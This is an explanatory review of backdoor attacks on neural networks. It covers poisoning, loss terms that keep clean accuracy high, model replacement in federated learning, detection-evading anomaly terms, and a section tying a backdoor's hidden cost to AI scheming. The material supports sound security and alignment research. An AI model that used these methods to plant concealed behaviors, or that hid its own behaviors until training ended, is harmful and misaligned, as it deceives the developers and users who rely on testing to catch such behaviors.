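# Backdoor attacks that optimize to preserve main-task performance

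## What is a backdoor, and why would it cost a model accuracy?

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that someone deliberately put into a machine-learning model. The model works as its owner expects on most inputs, but does what an attacker chose on inputs with one particular feature. Researchers have built backdoors into image classifiers, speech recognizers and language models. The risk arises because many developers gather training data from the internet, pay others to train their models, or download finished models from strangers.

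A user who receives a backdoored model can normally test it only on ordinary inputs. The attacker therefore has a reason to keep performance on those inputs high, and some attacks explicitly optimize for it.

### Terms and a running example

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a backdoor. A neural network sorts small photographs into ten classes, including cars and birds. The attacker wants it to label every car with a racing stripe as a bird and to label everything else correctly. The photographs come from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training images. Only 21 of its pictures show a car with a racing stripe.

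The **main task** is what the model is meant to do on ordinary inputs, which in this example is sorting photographs correctly. The **backdoor task** is the behavior the attacker chose, labeling striped cars as birds. The **trigger** is the input feature that activates this behavior, the racing stripe. Some real cars have racing stripes, so nobody has to alter a photograph to activate the backdoor. Other attacks use an artificial trigger, such as a bright pixel in one corner, which the attacker must add to the image.

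In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) wrote the two requirements as equations. Let θ\* be the backdoored model. For an ordinary input x with correct label y, the attacker wants θ\*(x) = y. For a triggered input x\*, the attacker wants θ\*(x\*) = y\*, where y\* is a label the attacker chooses.

**Clean accuracy** is accuracy on the main task, measured on inputs without the trigger. **Attack success rate** is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. **Accuracy cost** is the clean accuracy of a reference model without a backdoor minus that of the backdoored model, in percentage points. Suppose a network without a backdoor labels 92.0% of stripeless test photographs correctly, while a backdoored one labels 91.6% correctly and mislabels 95 of 100 striped cars as birds. The accuracy cost is 0.4 points and the attack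 success rate is 95%. Accuracy cost can be negative, since two training runs rarely produce exactly the same accuracy even when neither model has a backdoor.

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the **loss**. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. The **gradient** measures how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, so training can move all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. **Fine-tuning** is further training of an already trained network, usually on less data than the first round.

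### Ordinary poisoning

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the first backdoor attack of this kind on neural networks. It describes a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and accepts the result only if it reaches a set accuracy on images the firm has never seen. In **ordinary poisoning**, the dishonest firm copies some of the training images, adds a trigger to the copies, changes their labels, and trains on the mixture with the standard loss. Nothing in the loss specifically protects accuracy on the main task, but that accuracy holds up because most of the training data are still clean.

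The method barely reduced accuracy on clean images of handwritten digits. The baseline network, which had no backdoor, was 99.5% accurate. Gu and colleagues trained 90 backdoored versions, one for every pair of true digit and false digit. These versions' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the baseline's, and sometimes slightly lower.

On the harder task of classifying traffic signs, the network without a backdoor reached 90.0% accuracy. Three other networks were trained to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a trigger was present. The one triggered by a yellow square reached 89.3% (0.7 points lower), the one triggered by a picture of a bomb reached 87.1% (2.9 points lower), and the one triggered by a flower reached 90.2% (0.2 points higher). A fourth network, which gave a random wrong label to any sign with the yellow square, lost 3.6 points. In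 this experiment, a training objective designed to preserve accuracy could therefore have recovered at most 3.6 points, and the network triggered by a flower had no loss to recover.

Accuracy on some classes changed more than the average did. With the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, while accuracy on warning signs rose a little. On the digits, Gu and colleagues also found that raising the share of triggered images increased clean error and reduced error on the backdoor task. An attacker who can change only the data has to give up some clean accuracy to make the backdoor more reliable.

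### What different attackers control

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts attacks on machine learning by what the attacker can access. Control over the training data, the source code or the model itself matters most for backdoors, and each lets the attacker optimize something different.

| The attacker controls | The attacker can optimize |
|---|---|
| Training data only | The trigger and the choice and number of poisoned examples, but not the loss |
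| Training code | The loss, without seeing the data or the finished model |
| The whole training run | Data, loss and settings, with a check of clean accuracy after each attempt |
| A finished model's weights | A change to the weights, with limits on how far clean behavior may move |
| One participant in federated learning | That participant's own copy of the model, in any way at all |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker with access only to training data can backdoor large language models. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (fragments of text), and the number of malicious documents needed for a backdoor stayed nearly the same. The poisoned share of the largest dataset was therefore roughly forty times smaller than that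 of the smallest. If clean error rises with the poisoned share, as it did for Gu and colleagues, ordinary poisoning should reduce accuracy less as datasets grow.

An attacker who controls the loss can add a **preservation term**, meaning any part of the attacker's objective that rewards unchanged behavior on clean inputs. An attacker who has slipped malicious code into a training library can do this, but must fix the method in advance and never sees the resulting model. An attacker who runs the whole training can try again until the clean accuracy looks right. Even this attacker lacks the customer's test images, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) point out in *Fine-Pruning*, and has to estimate the accuracy the customer will measure from other data. Someone who tampers with a finished model may have no training data, and then the original model's outputs are the natural standard for what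 to preserve.

**Federated learning** trains a shared model on data held by many participants. In each round, a server sends the current model to a random selection of participants, such as smartphones. Each one trains its copy on its own private data and sends back an update, which is the difference between the new weights and the old. The server then adds the average of these updates to the shared model. A dishonest participant controls its own data, training and update, but not the averaging or anyone else's training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that ordinary poisoning works badly here because the honest updates cancel most of the dishonest one, and the shared model soon loses the backdoor. They instead used model replacement, which enlarges the dishonest update so that it survives the averaging.

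### Reasons to expect a cost

The main task and the backdoor task contradict each other on some inputs. The main task requires the network to label a striped car as a car, while the backdoor task requires it to label the same car as a bird. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov concluded that a naturally occurring trigger must appear in only a small fraction of all inputs. With 21 striped cars among tens of thousands of photographs, the direct loss of accuracy is negligible, but it would not be if the trigger were "any red car".

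Clean accuracy is measured only on inputs without the trigger, so this contradiction lowers it only when it also affects how the network classifies similar clean inputs. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on two CIFAR-10 classes, poisoned 5% of the training set, and varied the strength of the trigger. Clean accuracy rose as the trigger grew stronger. With a faint trigger, the poisoned pictures look like ordinary members of their true class but have the wrong label, so fitting them disrupts how the network classifies clean pictures. A strong trigger makes the poisoned pictures easier to distinguish from clean ones, so fitting them causes less disruption.

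Their formula for a simple linear classifier shows the size of the effect. Let φ be the poisoned share of the training set. If the trigger has zero strength, the poisoned examples are just mislabeled data, and the classifier's weight on the real difference between the classes is multiplied by 1 − 2φ, which is 0.9 when φ is 5%. With a very strong trigger, the weight approaches what it would have been without the poisoned examples. The shrinkage lowers accuracy because a classifier fitted to limited data also has random error in its weights, and that error matters more when the signal is weaker.

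A backdoor can also lower accuracy because it has to share the network's weights with the main task. An attacker would ideally add a small separate network to detect the trigger, but the customer usually fixes the architecture. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that seemed to respond only to the trigger. They amplified the inputs to these neurons, then had the network retrained on Swedish signs. Tenfold amplification lowered clean accuracy from 74.9% to 71.3%, and hundredfold amplification lowered it to 59.4%. The neurons evidently affected how the network classified clean signs too, at least after retraining on the new set.

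The third reason applies to attackers who start from a trained model. Fine-tuning on new examples tends to overwrite what a network learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If every fine-tuning example carries the trigger, the gradient contains no information about the main task, so training does nothing to preserve the old behavior. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore mixed clean images into every batch of the attacker's training. A few hundred clean images were enough for the racing stripe, but they needed 20,000 for a pixel pattern that had to work on any photograph. With fewer, the network classified most inputs as birds, whether or not they carried the trigger.

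### The reason to expect little

Large networks have more neurons than their main task needs, which leaves capacity for something else, such as a backdoor. Liu and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that detect visual features) of three backdoored networks, starting with those least active on clean inputs. They had to remove between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons before the backdoor failed, and clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point.

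Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, formalize the idea of spare room as *memorization capacity*, which is defined for a family of classifiers and a correct classifier within it. It is the largest number of separate groups of inputs, none of which ever occur in ordinary data, such that for every way of assigning labels to the groups, some classifier in the family produces those labels and still agrees with the correct classifier on ordinary data. If the memorization capacity is zero, a backdoor as they define it is impossible. If it is at least one, a classifier exists that carries a backdoor without losing any clean accuracy.

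The digit experiment fits this picture. Gu and colleagues placed their trigger in a corner that was dark in every clean image. A weight attached to a pixel that is always zero has no effect on clean inputs, so a backdoor that uses it doesn't reduce clean accuracy. Racing stripes share edges and colors with ordinary cars, so a trigger of that kind would probably reduce accuracy somewhat more. Manoj and Blum's result is about which classifiers exist, so experiments are needed to tell whether a real training run of limited length produces one that has the backdoor and keeps its clean accuracy.

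In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated what training finds in a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two bell-shaped clouds of data. If the attacker poisons a share π of one class, clean accuracy changes by an amount of order π², so for small π, poisoning a tenth as much data makes the change about a hundred times smaller. Accuracy on each class changes by more, in proportion to π, but it rises for one class and falls for the other, so these changes cancel in the average. A user could in principle see them by examining each class separately.

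Seddik and Seddik also measured clean accuracy on artificial data that matched the averages and spreads of three image collections, including CIFAR-10, and found it unchanged. This supports the formula well but is weaker evidence about deep networks on real photographs. Their derivation assumes unlimited data, which removes the random error that Flynn and colleagues identified as the source of the accuracy loss. The two analyses are compatible, and together they suggest that a backdoor reduces accuracy least when data are plentiful, the poisoned share is tiny and the trigger is easy to distinguish from everything else.

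### Why the cost matters for scheming

A model is **scheming** when it behaves well in training in order to keep or gain the power to pursue other goals later. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) uses the word only for models that understand their training process and perform well in it for that purpose.

A schemer would resemble a backdoored model in that it would usually do the main task well but behave differently in certain circumstances. Training favors whatever performs best, so it pushes against a reserved behavior that lowers accuracy on the main task. If accuracy doesn't fall, this particular protection is missing. Carlsmith expects scheming to require extra computation, because a schemer must work out that good performance serves its goals and keep checking whether the time to act has come. He roughly estimates that the first step alone would take 0.1% of the computation in a hypothetical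 network, and he allows that the effect of this extra work could be negligible next to other influences on training. Backdoors offer a way to measure directly how much accuracy a reserved behavior takes away, although attackers insert them on purpose, and recognizing a trigger such as a racing stripe takes far less work than deciding when to defect.

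## How does optimizing for the main task differ from ordinary poisoning?

The difference is smaller than the names suggest, because ordinary poisoning already optimizes for the main task. Suppose a training set contains η poisoned examples for every clean one. The average loss over the whole set is then

mixed loss = (clean loss + η × backdoor loss) / (1 + η),

where the clean loss is the average over the clean examples and the backdoor loss is the average over the poisoned ones. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, build their analysis on this identity. Since 1 + η is a constant, training on the mixture minimizes the clean loss plus η times the backdoor loss, whether or not the attacker gave any thought to the main task. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) gives the objective for a backdoored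 language model as clean loss plus λ times backdoor loss, where λ is a number the attacker chooses. With λ = η, that is ordinary poisoning.

Even a well-known attack that controls all of a participant's training may do no more for the main task than mix clean images with triggered ones. The mixed batches that Bagdasaryan and colleagues used for the racing stripe contained 20 images with the trigger and 44 clean ones, so η was about 0.45. One version of their attack adds a term to the loss, but that term helps the attack evade detection by penalizing updates that the server might flag as unusual.

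Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derive limits on the error of a model trained on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. They measure error by how far the model's predictions are from the best possible ones. If a share ρ of the training data is poisoned, the error on clean inputs is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the error on the mixture, plus a term that shrinks as the trigger moves inputs further from the clean data. For triggered inputs, the factor is 1/ρ. When 1% of the data is poisoned, the factors are 1.01 and 100, so a model that fits the mixture well must also do well on the main task but could still fail at the backdoor. When 50% is poisoned, both factors are 2.

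### Kinds of preservation term

Attackers who control more than the data can adjust the coefficients in the sum, add terms to it, or restrict which of the network's weights can change. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) describes backdoor attacks in general as optimization over both clean and triggered inputs. On that view, the attacks below differ mainly in how they represent good behavior on clean inputs.

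| Preservation term | What the attacker does | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted clean loss | Minimizes clean loss + λ × backdoor loss, with λ fixed in advance | Clean examples with labels |
| Adaptive coefficients | Minimizes the same sum, but recomputes the coefficients during training | Clean examples with labels, and control of the loss |
| Closeness to the original weights | Penalizes or limits the change in the network's weights | The original model |
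| Closeness to the original outputs | Penalizes changes in the network's outputs on clean inputs | The original model and clean inputs, which need no labels |
| Closed-form edit | Calculates a change to selected weights from a formula instead of training | The original model and statistics on how it processes ordinary inputs |

Attackers usually find a fixed coefficient by trial and error. *FlowHijack* (2026) describes a backdoor in models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its loss has a coefficient of 1 for normal performance and 0.05 for the backdoor, chosen after trying 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A third term, also with a coefficient of 0.05, makes the triggered movements look natural to evade detection. An attacker who cannot observe the training cannot experiment like this, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had their code recompute the coefficients from the gradients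 during training.

The simplest way to stay close to the original weights is to add a penalty proportional to the sum of their squared changes. This penalty treats every weight alike, although some matter far more to the main task than others. Elastic weight consolidation, a technique for reducing catastrophic forgetting, therefore multiplies each squared change by an estimate of how sensitive the clean loss is to that weight. Penalizing the absolute size of the changes instead leaves most weights exactly as they were.

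Some attacks combine several ways of preserving main-task performance. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) limited how far any single weight could move and, within that limit, minimized a loss based on the original model's predictions and the trigger. In logit anchoring, Zhang and colleagues trained on an ordinary mixture of clean and poisoned data and penalized changes in the network's output scores. Closed-form edits, such as BadEdit, are mostly used on language models.

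### The cheapest small change to a trained model

For an attacker who starts from a trained model and changes it only slightly, a simplified calculation shows how much main-task performance these terms could preserve.

Let d be the list of changes to the weights. Training has brought the clean loss to a minimum, so its gradient is zero and a small change raises it by about ½dᵀHd. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the clean loss curves upward in each direction. The backdoor loss is not at a minimum, so it changes by about gᵀd, where g is its gradient. To reduce the backdoor loss by D, the attacker needs a change that satisfies gᵀd = −D.

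Many changes satisfy this condition, and the attacker wants the one that raises the clean loss least. At that point, shifting d slightly without altering gᵀd cannot reduce the clean loss any further. This is true only if Hd is a multiple of g, so d must be a multiple of H⁻¹g. The condition gᵀd = −D then fixes its length:

d = −D · H⁻¹g / (gᵀH⁻¹g), which raises the clean loss by D² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g).

An attacker who ignores the main task would instead move straight down the gradient of the backdoor loss:

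d = −D · g / |g|², which raises the clean loss by D² · gᵀHg / (2|g|⁴).

Suppose a network has only two weights. The clean loss curves 100 times as sharply for the first weight as for the second, so H = diag(100, 1). The backdoor loss depends equally on both, so g = (1, 1), and the attacker needs to lower it by D = 1. The change that does this with the smallest increase in clean loss lowers the first weight by about 0.01 and the second by 0.99, and it raises the clean loss by 0.495. Following the backdoor gradient alone lowers both weights by 0.5 and raises the clean loss by 12.6, about 25 times as much. These numbers are invented to show the mechanism, not estimated from a real network.

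The attacker doesn't need a special objective to find the cheap route. Proposition 1 of Zhang and colleagues covers an attacker who tunes a trained model on a mixture of clean and poisoned data. When this training converges, the gradients of the two parts of the loss must cancel. Near the original model the clean part has gradient Hd and the backdoor part has gradient ηg, so Hd + ηg = 0 and

d = −ηH⁻¹g.

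This direction raises the clean loss least for a given drop in backdoor loss. If the attacker picks η so that the backdoor loss falls by exactly D, the clean loss rises by D² / (2gᵀH⁻¹g), the minimum derived above. To this approximation, ordinary poisoning is already optimal, and an explicit preservation term cannot reduce the rise any further. The clean loss rises with the square of η, much as Seddik and Seddik found that accuracy changed with the square of the poisoned share in their single neuron.

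A plain penalty on weight changes can even hurt main-task performance. The shortest d that satisfies gᵀd = −D lies along the backdoor gradient, so an attacker who used only this penalty, with no clean data, would increase the main-task loss by 12.6 in the example. Adding the penalty to a mixture that already contains enough clean data moves the solution partway toward this more damaging change. When Zhang and colleagues tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier on the full training data, the plain penalty reduced clean accuracy from 94.79% with ordinary poisoning to 94.22%. Weighting the penalty by curvature avoids the problem, at least in principle. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) does this with a Hessian-based accuracy term, in an attack that hides a backdoor in the rounding of a network's weights to fewer bits.

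The least damaging change raises the clean loss less when the curvature is lower in a direction that helps the backdoor. If the second weight in the example had a curvature of 0.01 instead of 1, this change would raise the clean loss by only 0.005, while following the backdoor gradient alone would still raise it by 12.5. Zhang and colleagues point out that in logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, the curvature depends on how much the clean inputs vary. They therefore expect a backdoor to do little damage if its trigger is in a blank corner of an image or is a rare word.

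In the limiting case, the clean data do not vary in the trigger's direction. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that a linear classifier trained with one poisoned example in such a direction gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as a classifier trained without it. Training in effect fits two separate classifiers and adds them, and the malicious one does not affect clean inputs because they have no component in the direction it uses. Manoj and Blum showed that the attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If a linear classifier has many more dimensions than the data occupy, a random trigger lies mostly in the unused ones.

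Several assumptions limit what this calculation can tell us about deep networks:

- **The change must be small.** Zhang and colleagues found that poisoned weights ended 2.1 units from the original when they tuned the trained model on the full data, and 44.1 units away when they started from random weights. The calculation is plausible for the tuned model, but it does not apply to training from scratch.
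- **Training must run long enough.** *BadDet+* (2026), on backdoors in object detectors, notes that the clean gradient almost vanishes near a clean optimum, so the attack term dominates. The first steps therefore follow the expensive route, and the clean data correct the course only once the weights have moved. An attacker who uses mostly poisoned data and stops as soon as the backdoor works may stop before that correction.
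- **Loss is not accuracy.** The clean loss can rise without changing which class the network ranks first. Making a backdoor reliable may also require a reduction in backdoor loss too large for the straight-line approximation gᵀd.

### A hypothesis about scarce clean data

Proposition 1 also assumes that the attacker's clean examples represent the main task. An attacker with only a few of them trains on an estimate of H that may be poor. If the sample in the two-weight example makes both weights appear equally important, tuning on the mixture changes both by 0.5 and raises the main-task loss by 12.6 instead of 0.495. If the sample swaps the two curvatures, so that the second weight looks like the sensitive one, the loss rises by 49.

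This suggests the hypothesis, to be tested against the attacks in later sections, that **explicit preservation terms help most when the attacker has too little clean data to represent the main task.** With plenty of clean data, ordinary poisoning should come close to the best available result. With little clean data, the original model contains information that the sample lacks, because its weights were learned from the full training set and its outputs give a score for every class, while a label gives only the correct class.

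The outputs may be especially useful because the standard loss is insensitive to some changes in them. Zhang and colleagues showed that, for a linear model, the effect of a small change in the scores on the clean loss depends on the model's confidence. With two classes, the effect is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. This factor is 0.25 when the model is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Under the standard loss, a few images that the model already classifies confidently therefore do little to stop its scores from changing. A penalty on changes in the scores applies to those images at full strength.

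The results on CIFAR-10 are consistent with the hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues' original model had a clean accuracy of 94.72%. Ordinary poisoning with the full training data left it at 94.79%, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. With only 640 images, ordinary poisoning reduced it to 93.58%, a drop of 1.14 points, of which logit anchoring recovered 0.83. However, the drop is measured against the original model, not one tuned on the same 640 images without a backdoor, so some of it may come from further training on a small sample rather than from the backdoor.

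*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) also provides some theoretical support. It gives an upper limit on a network's clean error after training on N examples, some of them poisoned. One part of the limit is proportional to the error on the poisoned training set, and the other shrinks like 1/√N, so the second part is about nine times as large for 640 examples as for 50,000. The limit therefore allows a larger loss of accuracy with less data, but doesn't show that it will happen.

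A good test would use the same model and trigger, vary the number of clean examples, and compare ordinary poisoning at its best mixing ratio against an attack using the best explicit term. The two attacks would need equal attack success rates, because an attacker can always preserve clean accuracy by accepting a weaker backdoor. In the calculation above, for example, halving D cuts the rise in clean loss to a quarter. If the hypothesis is right, the explicit term's advantage should shrink toward zero as clean data increase. The hypothesis would be wrong if the advantage stayed just as large with the full training set, or if explicit terms didn't help preserve clean accuracy when clean data were scarce.

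In a model trained from scratch on a full dataset, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's adaptive coefficients gave about 1.6 points more main-task accuracy than fixed, equal ones. This is some evidence to the contrary, but it isn't conclusive because equal coefficients may have been a bad choice.

### Errors that no optimization removes

All of this applies to inputs without the trigger. When the trigger occurs naturally, as racing stripes do, the main task and the backdoor require different outputs for some of the same inputs, and no coefficient or penalty can make the model produce both. Optimization can only keep the model from also misclassifying similar inputs, such as green trucks when the trigger is a green car.

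The unavoidable loss depends on how common the trigger is. If a share r of natural inputs carries it, errors on those inputs lower accuracy on all natural inputs by at most r. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars, about 0.05% of its 60,000 images, so a backdoor that labels every green car a bird lowers accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, or about five images in a test set of 10,000. For comparison, when Zhang and colleagues ran their ordinary poisoning attack on CIFAR-10 five times, with a different sample of 640 images each time, clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.19 points.

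The actual loss is smaller than r when the attacker's label is sometimes correct. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov backdoored a film-review classifier so that it labels every review mentioning the director Ed Wood as positive. Only negative reviews that mention Wood become new errors. Few of the 5,000 test reviews contained the name, and accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.3%.

Clean accuracy excludes errors on natural inputs that contain the trigger. A user who tests on all natural inputs would count these errors and could report a slightly larger drop in accuracy for the same model. If the trigger is artificial and never occurs in ordinary data, the two measurements are the same.

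## How does model replacement in federated learning keep the main task intact?

An attacker who uses model replacement trains a backdoored model that still performs the main task, then scales up the resulting update so that the server's averaging reproduces this model almost exactly. Only the training protects main-task performance, because scaling carries whatever the training produced, good or bad, into the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues released the method in 2018 and presented it at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020.

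### The averaging rule

Let G be the shared model at the start of a round, written as a list of its weights. The server selects m of the n participants, and participant i trains its copy of G into a local model Lᵢ. The server then computes the new shared model:

G_new = G + (η/n) × [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ − G)].

Here η is the server's learning rate, which determines how far the shared model moves in each round. The previous section used the same letter for an unrelated quantity, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. If η = n/m, the new shared model is the average of the m local models. With a smaller η, the shared model moves only part of the way toward that average.

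This rule counts every participant equally. The original federated averaging algorithm, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, instead weights each local model by the number of examples it was trained on. Equal weights prevent a dishonest participant from gaining influence by overstating its dataset size, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *BackFed*, a benchmark of federated backdoor attacks.

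Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a useless network. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images and averaged each pair. The average performed badly when the two networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. Federated learning relies on this shared starting point, since all participants start each round from G. The attacker also starts from G, so the backdoored model is a modified version of the shared model.

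### Why a scaled update replaces the shared model

Suppose the attacker is participant m and has trained a backdoored model X. The attacker wants the new shared model to equal X. Putting X on the left side of the averaging rule and solving for the model that the attacker must submit gives

submission = G + (n/η)(X − G) − [(L₁ − G) + … + (Lₘ₋₁ − G)].

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the square brackets. Late in training, however, they nearly cancel. The shared model has already learned what the participants' data have in common, so each honest update mostly reflects peculiarities of one participant's data, and these point in different directions. Dropping the brackets leaves

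submission ≈ G + (n/η)(X − G).

The attacker therefore multiplies the update by a scaling factor of n/η before sending it.

For example, a weight in the shared model is 0.50, and the attacker's training moves it to 0.52. If n/η is 100, the attacker multiplies the change of 0.02 by 100 and submits 0.50 + 2.00 = 2.50. The server subtracts 0.50, divides the difference by 100 and adds the result to the old value, which gives 0.52. Without the scaling, the weight would have moved only to 0.5002.

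The honest updates need not cancel exactly for the main task to survive. Substituting the scaled submission into the averaging rule gives

G_new = X + (η/n) × (sum of the honest updates).

The new shared model is thus the attacker's model plus the step that the honest participants would have contributed anyway, so the attack keeps their progress from that round. If their changes to the weight in the example add up to 0.30, the weight ends at 0.523 instead of 0.52.

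Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that participants' updates are almost perpendicular to one another, which indicates how large this extra step is. If 99 honest updates have equal length and are exactly perpendicular, their sum is about ten times as long as one of them, by Pythagoras's theorem. Dividing by 100 leaves a step about a tenth as long as a single honest update, so the shared model ends up close to X.

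The same argument applies when the server weights participants by dataset size. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) gives the scaling factor for that case as the number of examples held by all the selected participants divided by the number the attacker holds. An attacker with 500 of 50,000 examples would again need a factor of 100.

### What protects the main task

The shared model ends up close to X, so its clean accuracy is roughly that of X. Main-task performance therefore depends on how the attacker trains X, because the scaling cannot restore accuracy on ordinary photographs if X has lost it.

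In the version of the attack called **constrain-and-scale**, the attacker minimizes

α × classification loss + (1 − α) × anomaly loss,

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker fixes in advance. (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov later balanced their objectives automatically, in an attack through malicious code.)

The classification loss protects the main task because the attacker computes it on batches that mix clean and backdoor examples, so it includes both the clean loss and the backdoor loss. Changing α does not change the balance between the two tasks, since α multiplies both losses. The objective for the main task is therefore the same as in ordinary poisoning.

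The anomaly loss is instead meant to evade detection by the server. Some versions penalize distance from the shared model, much like the weight penalties in the previous section, and might preserve some clean accuracy as a side effect. An early version of the paper notes that a backdoored model kept close to the shared one can remain reasonably accurate on the main task, with some loss of attack success. But when Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared training with and without the anomaly term, they looked at attack success and resemblance to the shared model, so the comparison doesn't show how much main-task accuracy the term preserves, if any.

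The attacker can also limit the damage by using a low learning rate, so that each step changes the weights only slightly, and by stopping training once the backdoor loss falls below a chosen threshold. Both tend to keep X near G, although stopping early may leave too few steps for the clean examples to correct the damage done early in training.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried a lower initial learning rate on CIFAR-10, with one or two dishonest participants in the poisoned round. The model kept high main-task accuracy, and attack success did not dip temporarily after the attack, as it did in other runs. But they also reduced the scaling in this experiment, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

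Honest participants also help preserve main-task accuracy, because they continue to train the shared model on the main task after the poisoned round. If X makes new mistakes on ordinary inputs, their updates should gradually correct those mistakes. Clean accuracy can therefore be normal many rounds later even if the attack reduced it at first. An attacker who delivers a finished classifier to a customer does not benefit from this later training.

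### Scaling after training

**Train-and-scale** is a simpler version of the attack. The attacker trains the backdoored model X on the classification loss alone, with no anomaly term, and then picks a scaling factor that keeps the submitted update within a size limit. Only the scaling step is designed to avoid detection, and the training objective is ordinary poisoning on one participant's data.

A factor below n/η only partly replaces the shared model. If the factor is 50 in the one-weight example, the weight ends at 0.51, halfway between the old shared model and the attacker's. In the approximation from the previous section, the clean loss rises with the square of the change, so moving half the distance gives half the intended reduction in backdoor loss and a quarter of the rise in clean loss. Partial replacement should therefore help preserve main-task performance. It may still be enough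 for the backdoor to work, since a model can rank the attacker's answer first well before the backdoor loss reaches its minimum. In the word-prediction experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues achieved high attack success with factors below n/η.

A scaling factor above n/η overshoots X. Bagdasaryan and colleagues report that even a large overshoot did not break the shared model's accuracy, but *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that scaling up the weights reduced accuracy in its tests.

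### The experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks. For image classification, they divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants, and the server selected 10 in each round. For predicting the next word a user would type, they used Reddit text divided among 83,293 participants, and the server selected 100 in each round. In the second task, n/η was 100, so the server simply averaged the 100 local models.

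The backdoors used naturally occurring triggers, such as cars with racing stripes. In one word-prediction backdoor, the attacker wanted the model to complete the trigger phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

On both tasks, a single poisoned round raised the attack success rate to nearly 100%. The basic mechanism still works against a server that simply averages updates. Dao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 99.4% on CIFAR-10 when dishonest participants submitted scaled updates in only one round.

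Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe main-task accuracy as essentially unaffected. They also state that an attacker who controls fewer than 1% of the participants can keep the backdoor in the shared model without reducing main-task accuracy. They support these claims mostly with charts and prose, so any loss of accuracy is hard to calculate. A collapse would be visible in a chart, but a loss of a few tenths of a point is difficult to see when accuracy fluctuates from round to round.

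In a harder test, the attacker inserted ten word-prediction backdoors at once. Every training batch contained examples of all ten, and the attacker trained until each reached 95% success in the local model. Immediately after the poisoned round, the shared model achieved at least 90% success on every backdoor. Main-task accuracy fell by less than 1%, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider negligible because accuracy on this task fluctuates anyway.

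The size of that loss depends on what "1%" means. "How To Backdoor Federated Learning" puts the maximum accuracy of word prediction at about 20%, since people's next words are hard to guess. If the drop was just under one percentage point, the model lost up to a twentieth of its correct predictions. If it was 1% of the original accuracy, the loss was under 0.2 points. On either reading, ten backdoors together did limited damage. One backdoor probably did less, but the test cannot establish that it would leave accuracy unchanged.

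### The comparison with ordinary poisoning

In the baseline attack in these experiments, a dishonest participant trained on a mix of clean and backdoor examples and submitted the result without scaling. On CIFAR-10, an attacker using this method needed to control 20% of the participants to match the success that model replacement achieved with 1%. The difference was even greater when the trigger was an artificial pixel pattern. Model replacement inserted that backdoor, while the baseline's backdoor accuracy stayed at 10%. A model without a backdoor would score the same, because a tenth of the test images are birds, the attacker's target label.

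According to the paper's introduction, model replacement in a word-prediction task reaches a 50% attack success rate with 8 compromised participants, while ordinary poisoning needs 400. The results section instead gives 0.01% and 2.5% of participants. The 0.01% matches the 8 participants, but 2.5% is about 2,080 people, not 400, and an earlier version of the paper gives 4,000. Ordinary poisoning therefore needs at least 50 times as many compromised participants as model replacement, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

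These success rates are averages over 100 rounds. With 8 dishonest participants among 83,293 and 100 selected per round, the attacker can expect about one selection in that period. Model replacement can succeed here because one selection is enough, which is not true of an unscaled update.

Both attacks protect the main task in the same basic way, by training on clean and backdoor examples together. The comparison between them measures how many participants an attacker needs. It doesn't measure whether one preserves more main-task accuracy, which would require comparing that accuracy at the same attack success rate. The experiments suggest that clean data in the mixture, a well-trained starting model and a small change were enough to avoid obvious damage to the main task.

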